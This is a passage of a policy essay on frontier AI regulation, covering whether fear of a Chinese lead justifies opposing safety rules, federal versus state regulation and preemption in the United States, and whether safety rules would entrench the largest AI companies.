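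China has also limited the burden on its companies. Before the rules took effect, regulators dropped a general licensing requirement and an accuracy standard that no chatbot could have met. Most leading models later passed the process within weeks, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. The legal scholar Angela Zhang, whom Abiri cites, argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

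Regulation has since become stricter. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports more intense enforcement, driven by requirements to label AI-generated content and by new rules for particular sectors. China still has no comprehensive AI law, though Beijing said in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one. In November it was also preparing safety standards covering AI from development to deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). The standards are partly meant to address the possibility of AI escaping human control, but no completed rules or start date had appeared.

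China's existing rules protect the Communist Party's control over information more than they guard against catastrophe. They cover services offered to the public, so a company can train a dangerous model and use it internally without going through the same process. The rules show that Beijing will delay its companies for a purpose it considers important, but they don't show that it would do so to reduce catastrophic risk.

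If safety rules slowed American companies, Chinese companies might slow down too, even without rules of their own. Toner and colleagues argued in 2023 that Chinese companies depended heavily on reproducing foreign research, so slower progress abroad would probably slow them as well. They seem less dependent now. A model from the Chinese company Zhipu reached the top of a global ranking for coding in 2026. But American concern about distillation suggests that Chinese developers still learn a good deal from American models and would have less to copy if American companies slowed down.

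### Would a Chinese lead be worse?

One reason to fear a Chinese lead is that Chinese developers might be less careful and so more likely to cause a disaster. The evidence that they are less careful is mixed. China's planned standards address loss of control over AI, and American companies have loosened some of their safety commitments under competitive pressure. On the other hand, China's leading companies release many open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, though they already do this without being in the lead.

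The other reason is that China's government might use powerful AI to dominate its own people or other countries, even if the technology worked as intended. China is already an authoritarian state with extensive surveillance, so the fear of repression at home is well founded. That repression does not necessarily make China a threat to other countries, since a government can oppress its citizens without attacking its neighbours. Each side might also see the other's defensive measures as hostile and respond with more of its own, a problem that international relations scholars call the security dilemma.

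This argument risks counting the same harm twice. If Amodei's 25 percent estimate already includes a lasting dictatorship built on AI, he cannot add that outcome again as a separate harm from a Chinese lead.

### A worked example

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if the United States leads and 15 percent if China does, and China has a 20 percent chance of leading. The total risk is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 15% = 11%

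Now suppose a safety rule lowers the risk under an American lead to 8 percent but raises China's chance of leading to q. The total becomes

(1 − q) × 8% + q × 15% = 8% + q × 7%

The total risk with the rule is lower than the 11 percent risk without it as long as China's chance of leading stays below about 43 percent. The rule could therefore double China's chance of leading and still make the world safer. Each extra percentage point in that chance adds only 0.07 points to the total risk, because a Chinese lead is 7 points more dangerous than a regulated American one.

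The case for the rule is weaker if a Chinese lead would be bad even without a catastrophe. Suppose it would be one fifth as bad as a catastrophe. The expected harm from a Chinese lead then equals that of a 32 percent risk of catastrophe (15% + 0.2 × 85%), and the expected harm without the rule equals that of a 14.4 percent risk. The rule then reduces expected harm only if China's chance of leading stays below about 27 percent.

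The table shows this limit for two rules. One cuts the risk under an American lead from 10 to 8 percent, and the other cuts it to 9.5 percent, as the weak rule in earlier examples did. China's chance of leading starts at 20 percent in every case.

| How bad a Chinese lead without catastrophe would be | Limit if the rule cuts the risk to 8% | Limit if the rule cuts the risk to 9.5% |
|---|---|---|
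| No worse than an American lead | 43% | 27% |
| One fifth as bad as a catastrophe | 27% | 22% |
| Half as bad as a catastrophe | 23% | 21% |

If a Chinese lead is at least one fifth as bad as a catastrophe, the weaker rule does more harm than good once it raises China's chance of taking the lead by about two percentage points. A small gain in safety therefore cannot justify a long delay. But the rules that do least for safety, such as transparency rules, usually also cause the least delay.

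One fifth is a high figure if the catastrophe is extinction, because someone who accepts it would rather face a 19 percent chance of everyone dying than a guaranteed Chinese lead in which nothing else went wrong. People who say the United States must win seldom say how much extra risk of extinction they would accept to ensure that.

#### What the example leaves out

In the example, the risks are the same however close the race is. In practice, American companies might rush if they saw China catching up, and lose some of the safety gained from the rule. If the risk under an American lead fell only to 9 percent, the 43 percent limit would drop to 33 percent. But American companies also race against each other, and a rule that binds all of them makes it safer for each to take its time. China might relax if American companies slowed down, or it might see an opportunity and speed up.

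The example also assumes that American rules do nothing to make Chinese AI safer. If the testing methods and safeguards that companies developed under the rule spread to China and cut the risk there from 15 to 13 percent, the limit would rise from 43 to 60 percent. But a developer in second place can also cause a catastrophe, so the rule achieves less when more of the risk comes from trailing developers outside American law.

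Governments can change China's chance of leading by other means. If export controls halved it to 10 percent while the rule was in force, the total risk would fall to 8.7 percent. This is the argument for Amodei's combination, but it holds only if the controls work. Abiri doubts they do, because the Chinese company DeepSeek matched a leading American model in early 2025 using chips the controls had not kept out. Ahmed, writing almost two years later, lists export controls among the pressures that may cause Chinese models to fall further behind.

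If an agreement led China to adopt a similar rule and its chance of leading stayed at 20 percent, the risk would be 8 percent under an American lead and 13 percent under a Chinese one, for a weighted average of 9 percent. American companies would also have less reason to fear losing the lead by being cautious.

### How both countries answered calls to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development and for talks with China, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk expressed support. Altman said that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, could win the Nobel Peace Prize for an agreement on AI safety, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

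This time politicians used the China argument against the executives. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump replied, according to Garekar. He said the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would cost the country its competitive edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies to be accountable for what they built, but he also stressed the importance of staying ahead of China.

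Trump called the fear of AI taking over a "hoax", so his position is consistent with his view of the danger. An executive who thinks the danger is real needs a different argument for the same position.

The Chinese government was no more receptive. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead by criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Analysts quoted by Global Times saw the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. State media have an interest in presenting it that way, but Amodei's plan did ask China to accept limits on its progress while the United States continued to deny it advanced chips. Export controls may make it safer for American companies to slow down, but they also make it harder to persuade China to do the same.

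At a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, senior Chinese experts again rejected US calls to slow frontier AI research. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict it "simply because of one concern or another" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

But Gao was willing to restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, called for mandatory incident reporting and pointed out that civil aviation combines strict safety rules with continuing innovation. California already requires incident reports, and Amodei proposed an FAA-style system in June. Beijing may not adopt these advisers'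 views, but they suggest that China is more likely to match American rules on particular dangers than to agree to a general slowdown.

After Trump and Xi met in September, the two governments also took a first step towards cooperation by announcing a dialogue on AI risks and a system for notifying each other of AI incidents. Kanchwala reports that the status of both was unclear by December. Gong said the countries still had to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents to report.

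### What the argument can justify at ten percent

A person who expects a ten percent risk of catastrophe can consistently oppose a safety rule because of China only if they believe the rule would increase China's chance of taking the lead by enough to outweigh the safety it adds. This is easy to believe about a long pause that binds only American companies. It is also plausible for a pre-release approval process that takes many months, since the American lead may be no longer than that.

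The same argument is weak against most of the rules that companies have fought. Complying with SB 53 barely shortens a lead of several months. SB 1047 would have required more work before release, but not official approval. Anyone who opposed it because of China would have to explain how its tests could delay American companies by months, or why even a small rise in China's chance of leading was too much.

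The argument depends on the size of the lead, so anyone who relies on it should also support measures that let companies be cautious while giving up less of that lead, such as stronger protection against model theft and negotiations with China over shared limits. Amodei has supported both while calling for rules at home, so his fear of a Chinese lead is consistent with his estimate of the risk. Altman's 2025 request for regulation that would not slow companies down is harder to reconcile with a ten percent risk, though he has never given a figure. By September 2026, he too was asking the United States and China to reach an agreement.

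## Should only national governments regulate frontier AI?

Only national governments can make an agreement between the United States and China. Several AI companies say the federal government should also be the only regulator of frontier AI within the United States, because the states would otherwise pass a "patchwork" of different laws. They argue that following many laws is expensive and that state officials know too little about weapons and national security to remove much of the risk.

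Someone who objects only to the level of government should accept the same rule from Congress.

### OpenAI's letter and Wiener's reply

OpenAI (2024) argued for federal rather than state regulation of frontier AI in a letter to Wiener on August 21, a week before the California Assembly voted on SB 1047. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that federal agencies were best placed to manage chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and that policy would become weaker and more fragmented if states competed with those agencies for the few available specialists. He also warned that engineers might leave California. He wrote that states could still regulate deepfakes and bias in hiring.

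The point about expertise is the strongest. Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon may require classified knowledge that California does not have. But SB 1047 left the testing to developers, so California would have needed experts mainly to check the results or to persuade a court that a risk was unreasonable.

Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue, but doubted that it would. He said that, by OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its data privacy law, leaving its residents with no protection. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* adds that he saw no point in companies leaving California, because the bill covered any company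 doing business there.

Wiener was mostly right about the letter. Kwon mentioned the bill's safety protocols, the attorney general's powers and a planned state board, but he objected only to a state being in charge of them, not to any required test or safeguard. But Wiener went too far when he said that OpenAI had called the core provisions "reasonable and implementable". Kwon had written only that the company supported the intent behind some of them.

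As Kwon described them, none of the federal measures he offered as an alternative would have stopped a developer from releasing a dangerous model. He praised President Biden's executive order, which he said contained voluntary commitments. Trump cancelled the order five months later. Kwon also praised three bills that OpenAI had endorsed, which would back the US AI Safety Institute, expand access to research resources, and fund AI education.

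### Counting other agreements as compliance

OpenAI made a more specific proposal a year later, while California was considering SB 53. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it had done either of two things:

- signed the EU's code of practice
- made a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body

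Recognising another regulator's work can save money without reducing safety. A company gains little from running the same test twice, and the European code is a serious substitute because an enforceable law backs it. OpenAI also moved away from the claim that only the US federal government should regulate when it accepted the code.

Signing either agreement would have been enough for a company to count as compliant, whether or not it kept to the agreement. Agreements with CAISI are voluntary, and Lehane did not say what they had to contain, so a company could have agreed to a few national security tests and then owed California no safety plan or incident reports. Lehane argued that federal agencies could run tests that states could not, which is a good reason for federal testing. But California doesn't need classified information to make a company publish its safety plan or to protect whistleblowers.

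A safer version would recognise another government's rule only if it was enforceable and at least as strict. SB 53 does this only for incident reporting, where it allows California to accept federal standards that are at least as strict as its own.

### How much do state laws conflict?

OpenAI (2025) warned that some of the 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures could "slow innovation without improving safety". Its CEO, Sam Altman, told the Senate that year that he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules, PBS reported. Thirty-eight states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025, according to ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*.

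Those totals cover AI laws of every kind, including the kinds Kwon had said states should pass. Very few states have laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and the laws in California and New York are much alike. A company still has to deal with two offices and compare two sets of definitions, but if it reports critical incidents to both states within New York's 72 hours, it also meets California's longer deadline.

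The companies had also already promised to do much of this work. The California State Senate described SB 53 as turning their voluntary safety commitments into law. By June 2026, OpenAI itself was writing in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) of an "emerging consensus" in state frontier safety laws, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that those laws form a patchwork.

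Even an extreme patchwork of state laws would cost little compared with the value of slightly reducing a ten percent risk of extinction. If all 50 states passed laws that each cost $80 billion over ten years, the earlier high estimate for SB 53, and companies could reuse none of their work, the total would be $4 trillion. That is a sixth of the value of lowering the risk to Americans by half a percentage point. For a disaster on the scale of Covid-19, however, the same reduction is worth only $92 billion, less than the cost of two such laws.

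A better argument for national rules is that the strictest state can end up setting the rules for the whole country. Developers release models nationwide, and few would give up California's market. If California required approval before release, its officials could delay a model for people in Texas, who cannot vote them out. This is a serious objection to a state approval system but a weak one to a transparency rule, because publishing a safety plan does not delay a model's release.

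State laws also have an advantage when legislators do not yet know which rules work. Several states can try different ones and copy the best, which makes lock-in less likely. New York decided to bring its law closer to California's, which shows that states can also converge without an order from Congress.

### The campaign to block state laws

In May 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, trace the proposal to Senator Ted Cruz and point out that Congress seemed unable to pass rules of its own.

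Amodei opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium in the New York Times that June, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" and asking for a federal transparency standard, according to The Verge Today's *Anthropic’s CEO wrote an op-ed against the proposed 10-year moratorium*. Without a federal plan, he wrote, the country would get "the worst of both worlds", with states unable to act and no national policy. Fortune quotes him as saying that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that in ten years "all bets are off". On those timelines, the moratorium could cover the whole period in which rules might matter. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* replied that Anthropic would benefit from rules that burdened its rivals.

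The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1. Republicans looked for another way to pass it in November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). After that attempt also failed, Trump signed an executive order on December 11 directing federal agencies to act against state AI laws (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*).

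The order created a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order's effect depends on court rulings and on how much states need the money. Latham & Watkins predicted legal hurdles in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards* (2025). According to Holland & Knight (2025), the order specifically targeted a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. That law covers hiring, which OpenAI said in 2024 was a suitable subject for states to regulate.

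#### Leading the Future

Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman back Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that AI super PACs wanted to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who promoted them.

Their most expensive contest was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future and Public First together spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him. Public First is a rival network that favors AI safety rules and has received money from Anthropic. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June. The figures come from an analysis by The Intercept, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

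Bores was a state legislator running for Congress, where he could have worked on the national law the industry said it wanted. If Leading the Future's only complaint had been that New York was regulating a national matter, it would have had little reason to keep him out of Congress. It may have feared that he would defend state powers there, but its opposition fits better with a dislike of the rules themselves.

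The campaign was less successful in November. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that candidates backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. Anger over data centers helped Democrats win control of Congress, as *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes. A moratorium with no federal rules attached now looks harder to pass, although the elections were not a referendum on frontier safety.

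### What would be left without state laws

If Congress had passed the moratorium, no federal safety law would have replaced the blocked state laws. Developers would still have faced ordinary lawsuits after an accident, and European rules if they sold their models in Europe. The federal government would also have had other tools.

Trump's June 2026 order invites developers to take part in voluntary testing by giving agencies access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. Mintz (2026) notes that the order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance. The White House does not plan to publish the framework for these reviews, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they are.

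The federal government can also pressure individual companies. Anthropic added cybersecurity safeguards before the Commerce Department lifted its June block on two of the company's models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners after the administration pressed it to stagger the release. The government can therefore get companies to make real changes without a safety law, but it decides case by case, and a later administration could do nothing. In an August letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office, senators called the approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and said it encouraged customers to adopt Chinese open-weight models (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

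Neither tool requires a developer to publish a safety plan or report a dangerous incident to an American regulator.

### Would OpenAI accept the same rule from Congress?

Altman has taken several positions on federal regulation. In May 2023 he proposed a licensing agency that could "take that license away" from a company to enforce safety standards, according to thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. This proposal would have been stricter than SB 1047.

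He had dropped the idea by April 2025. When asked about it at a TED conference, he said he had "learned more about how the government works" and no longer thought it was quite the right proposal, according to a transcript from The Singju Post. He still wanted outside safety tests for very advanced models but suggested companies might design the system themselves.

At the Senate hearing the next month, Cruz asked how harmful "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process" would be, and Altman answered that it would be "disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Altman was also nervous about "standards being set too early" and preferred the industry to work them out before the government adopted them. When asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set AI standards, the other three witnesses said yes, but Altman said, "I don't think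 we need it. It can be helpful."

Altman did not reject all regulation. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no and that some policy was good but could easily go too far. Cruz's question was loaded, and Schatz said he knew of nobody on the committee who was proposing European-style approval. According to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, Cruz later said that all four witnesses had called heavy-handed European-style rules disastrous at either the state or the federal level.

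*OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (Rozen, 2026) reports that Altman went to Washington in June 2026 to argue against compulsory approval of AI models and to ask for more money for testing at the Commerce Department. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the request as one for the "capacity to evaluate models rather than authority to block them".

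OpenAI's blueprint, published during the visit, went beyond funding and called for CAISI to evaluate the most capable models in a mandatory process, but "not to approve or block deployments" (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). Federal law would override state laws on the same risks. The blueprint mentioned "appropriate safeguards" and accountability for companies that broke their obligations, but didn't make clear what would happen if a test found a model too dangerous to release. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI had described the override of state laws in much more detail than the testing methods and institutions that would replace those laws.

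By 2026, OpenAI was willing to accept some federal duties in place of state ones. Compulsory federal tests are stricter in one respect than SB 53, which lets developers test their own models. OpenAI's objection to state transparency laws therefore seems to be partly about which level of government makes the rules.

It is harder to tell whether Altman would reject a federal version of SB 1047, because he rejected federal approval and that bill required none. But OpenAI's blueprint contained no clear equivalent of the bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases. Two years after telling Wiener that such matters should be left to the federal government, the company still had not asked for that rule at the federal level.

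#### Why Altman changed his mind

Altman's own explanation is that he learned how government works and came to fear that regulation would go too far. At the 2025 hearing, he said OpenAI often launched products later in Europe because of the long process there, and that he thought Europeans would miss models that were "quite safe and robust". This is a reasonable argument against a slow agency, but not against a fast one with the power to stop a dangerous release.

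Other explanations are less flattering. Thezvi, writing about the hearing, guesses that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the political mood, which had moved from restraining AI under Biden to building it under Trump. Rozen points out that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public in June 2026, and that federal requirements could reduce profits by slowing new models. The share sale can't explain much of the change, since Altman had abandoned licensing more than a year earlier. Commercial interest in general could explain more, but OpenAI was also a business in 2023, when he proposed the agency.

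There is little sign that Altman has lowered his estimate of the danger, though that would be the simplest explanation. At TED he still listed biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as big risks. The interviewer, Chris Anderson, asked whether he would press a button that would give his son a wonderful life but had a 10 percent chance of destroying the child. Altman said he would not, and that he did not feel he was doing that with his work. This suggests that he thinks the risk is below 10 percent, although he did not say so directly.

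### Replacing state rules or only removing them

Federal preemption means a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Its effect on safety depends on what the national law requires instead, and recent proposals differ widely.

| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Federal duties in their place |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | No state AI regulation for ten years | None |
| Trump's order (December 2025) | Lawsuits and threats to funding | None for developers |
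| OpenAI's blueprint (June 2026) | Overrides laws on the same frontier risks | Compulsory federal tests, with no power to block a release |
| Great American AI Act, a House draft (June 2026) | Freezes laws on AI development for three years | Audits of leading developers twice a year |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | Overrides state AI laws | Duty to design against catastrophe, and power to block a release |

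Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the Great American AI Act within hours of its release. A safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the Senate negotiators had published no text by mid-September and were still arguing over who would run the tests. Their draft would let companies challenge a blocked release in court. The Senate draft comes closest to offering companies the national version of SB 1047.

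Someone who expects a ten percent risk of extinction can support federal preemption of state rules if the federal rule is at least as strong. Such a rule would cover developers in every state, draw on classified knowledge and spare companies duplicate paperwork. But a weaker federal rule might make the country less safe if, for example, it replaced a state's ban on unreasonably risky releases with only a testing requirement.

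If the risk is ten percent, preempting state rules without replacing them is almost impossible to defend. Saving companies $80 billion would justify it only if the state laws removed less than about 0.02 percent of that risk. A supporter could answer that Congress will pass a better law later. If state laws remove 5 percent of the risk and a future federal law would remove 10 percent, blocking the states now is better than keeping their laws permanently only if Congress has more than a 50 percent chance of passing its law. Keeping the state laws until a federal law takes effect is safer than either option, because they would remain in force if Congress failed to act.

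A moratorium on state laws could still make sense if it made Congress more likely to act, but it would probably make Congress less likely to act. Companies that face several state laws have a reason to ask for a single national one, and a moratorium would remove that reason.

Amodei's opposition to the moratorium is therefore consistent with his estimate of the risk. Support for a strong federal law that overrode state laws would be too. OpenAI's current policy agenda supports preemption only "with a comprehensive federal framework in place". Someone who expects a ten percent risk could consistently accept that position if the framework were strong enough, but could not consistently accept OpenAI's March 2025 request for relief from state laws in return for a voluntary partnership with the federal government.

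## Would rules shield the largest companies from competition?

A single federal regulator would spare AI companies from dealing with 50 state governments, but it would also give the largest ones a single office to influence. Critics of safety laws often say that big developers want such a regulator because strict rules would keep smaller competitors out. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves instead of the public.

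### How a rule can protect the companies it binds

The theory goes back to *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He thought an industry with political power would rather have the government keep out new competitors than give it cash, because newcomers would claim a share of the cash. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between American states, had not let any new major carrier start since 1938.

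A rule can also protect an industry while appearing to protect the public. In the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which could damage roads. Stigler found that the weight limits tended to be stricter in states where railroads carried freight over short distances and trucks competed with them most. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so could take freight from the railroad.

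Even a rule sincerely meant to improve safety can favor large companies, because much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman: established drug companies can afford the trials that US regulators require far more easily than small innovators can, and the costs of the Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to close or sell.

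If an AI safety law cost every developer $10 million a year, a startup with $2 million in revenue could not survive it. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 2 percent of it on compliance, and Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, would spend about 0.015 percent.

Stigler stated his theory too broadly. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, lists his most famous claim first among the article's weaknesses, with the label "Stigler overclaims". His own evidence includes a case where politics helped small companies. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, and the largest received 3.8 percent. Legislators who exempt small AI developers are responding to similar pressures.

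### Who makes the charge, and against whom

Andreessen made the charge in the same 2023 essay in which he dismissed the idea of AI deciding to kill people. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's story of "bootleggers and Baptists", in which Baptists want a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons and bootleggers want it because it brings them customers. In Andreessen's version, the bootleggers are AI executives who hope regulation will protect them from startups and open-source software.

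That October, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, said some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. LeCun made the same accusation against Anthropic in November 2025, after it reported the automated cyberattack. "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," he told a US senator, according to Fortune. In June 2025, Huang said Amodei believed AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, which Amodei denied. Huang was accusing Amodei of wanting a monopoly, but not claiming that regulation would create one.

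The criticism grew after Amodei called for compulsory testing in June 2026. Eric Miller, a technology adviser, argued in *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that only rich companies could afford independent tests and that a ten-person startup could not cope with complex compliance rules.

In August the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks, who co-hosts the podcast, repeated his accusation of regulatory capture and said that a "DMV for AI" (after the state offices that license American drivers) would leave models waiting for approval. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though it regulates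 them. This shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but a restaurant costs far less to open than a frontier AI company.

Most of these critics have something to gain from weaker rules. Andreessen's firm invests in startups, Meta was releasing open-weight models when LeCun worked there, and Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone in the industry. Amodei has something to gain too, so motives can't establish whether rules would shield the largest companies from competition. That depends on what the rules require and whom they cover.

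### Amodei's reply

In a post on X on August 15, 2026, Amodei wrote that people in Silicon Valley too readily equate regulation with capture, while many people elsewhere see regulation as a limit on corporate power. He thought both views were too simple. He argued that AI concentrates power for reasons unrelated to regulation, because models improve as developers spend more on computing. Open-weight models help a little, but whoever has the most chips can still do the most with those models.

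He added that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. SB 53 and SB 1047 exempted companies below certain levels of revenue or training cost. The federal tests Anthropic favors would be more rigorous for frontier models than for others. Its preferred plan for pacing, a deliberate slowdown of AI development, would require slowing only the very best models, so competitors could catch up.

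The argument about computing costs is partly persuasive. A startup that cannot raise $1 billion to train a model cannot compete at the frontier, whether or not it would also have to pay for a safety test. But a rule could still make an already concentrated industry more concentrated. A company that has raised the $1 billion might lose its chance to compete if approval took a year.

Amodei's account of SB 1047 is also hard to reconcile with the record. He said its threshold was lower than SB 53's and that Anthropic objected to this. But the alternative Anthropic proposed in July 2024 used the same threshold as the final bill, $100 million in training costs. He may have been thinking of an earlier draft of the bill.

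### What the thresholds exempt

Miller's ten-person startup would almost certainly fall below the revenue and spending thresholds in Amodei's proposal. It would also have been exempt from SB 1047 unless it spent more than $100 million training a model, or more than $10 million adapting a model that the bill already covered. Most startups that could spend that much could also afford a safety plan.

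SB 53 puts most of its costs on the companies it supposedly shields from competition, because its $500 million revenue threshold limits its main duties to a few large companies. Amodei slightly overstated the exemption when he said it completely covers smaller companies. A developer below the threshold still has to report serious incidents if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations.

Fixed thresholds can cover more developers as computing gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's line of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. The EU has no revenue test for the duties that apply above that line, so small developers may eventually face them. California's revenue test would still spare small developers the most expensive duties.

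#### Indirect burdens on startups

Frazier notes that startups dispute that revenue exemptions free them from higher compliance burdens. For example, the burden could reach them through higher prices, since most AI startups build products on a larger company's model and pay to use it. If a law required filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons, and developers passed on the full 5 percent cost, a startup that spent $1 million a year on access would pay about $50,000 more. Its competitors would face similar increases, so the higher prices would raise costs across the industry but do little to protect its largest companies.

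A more serious burden could come from customers. A bank choosing between a large company's tested model and a startup's untested one might consider the tested model legally safer, even though the law allowed both. In that case, an exemption would not help the startup, which would need an affordable way to have its model tested voluntarily.

A growing company may also hesitate to cross a threshold that brings new duties all at once, though legislators can phase the duties in. Even though the statutes exempt startups, their complaint is a reason to measure what happens to small companies under these laws, as Frazier recommends.

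### Evidence from Europe's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides some of the best evidence on how a technology rule affects competition. It limits how companies collect and share personal data, and enforcement began in May 2018. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied its effect on the vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics.

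They repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site used. They measured concentration by squaring each vendor's percentage market share and adding up the results. This index runs from almost zero, when many small companies share a market, to 10,000 for a monopoly.

| Change since before enforcement | One week after | End of 2018 |
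|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | −14% | +0.3% |
| Concentration among all vendors | +17% | +0.6% |
| Advertising vendors per website | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25% | +6% |

Websites used fewer vendors but tended to keep the biggest. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor dropped one of them, it kept Google 98.9 percent of the time. Google and Facebook accounted for the whole rise in concentration; among the other vendors, it fell by 6 percent.

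The effect had mostly disappeared by the end of the year, but this is hard to interpret. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group of unaffected websites, and the industry was growing anyway. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until late 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old vendors because they didn't much fear punishment. A strictly enforced law might have had a more lasting effect. The study also didn't measure prices, so it doesn't show that websites or their users paid more.

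The GDPR gives critics of AI regulation a real example of a well-meant rule that helped the largest companies, at least briefly. But it applied to small companies as well as large ones, whereas SB 53 reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue. The closest parallel to the GDPR in AI would be a testing rule that had no exemptions, or one that made customers wary of exempt suppliers.

### When companies weaken or delay the rules

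Companies can also capture regulation by keeping it weak. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as policy that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. By this definition, blocking a useful rule can count as capture, and a company can profit from a rule without capture if the public benefits too.

Researchers conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They excluded anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI. Most of the experts worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three interviews included any discussion of companies using AI policy to affect competition. One expert in those interviews said that regulatory barriers to entry were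 irrelevant when training a model cost a billion dollars.

Another said AI companies were not yet seeking protection from competition because they had not succeeded in selling their products. That reason no longer applies, given Anthropic's revenue. A former congressional staffer described a subtler strategy, in which a large company asks the government to make its existing practices compulsory. The company then has little more to spend, while its competitors have to catch up. This is the most plausible way for Anthropic to gain from SB 53, which made developers publish the sort of safety plan Anthropic already had. But the competitors that would have to catch up are other large companies, such as Meta and xAI.

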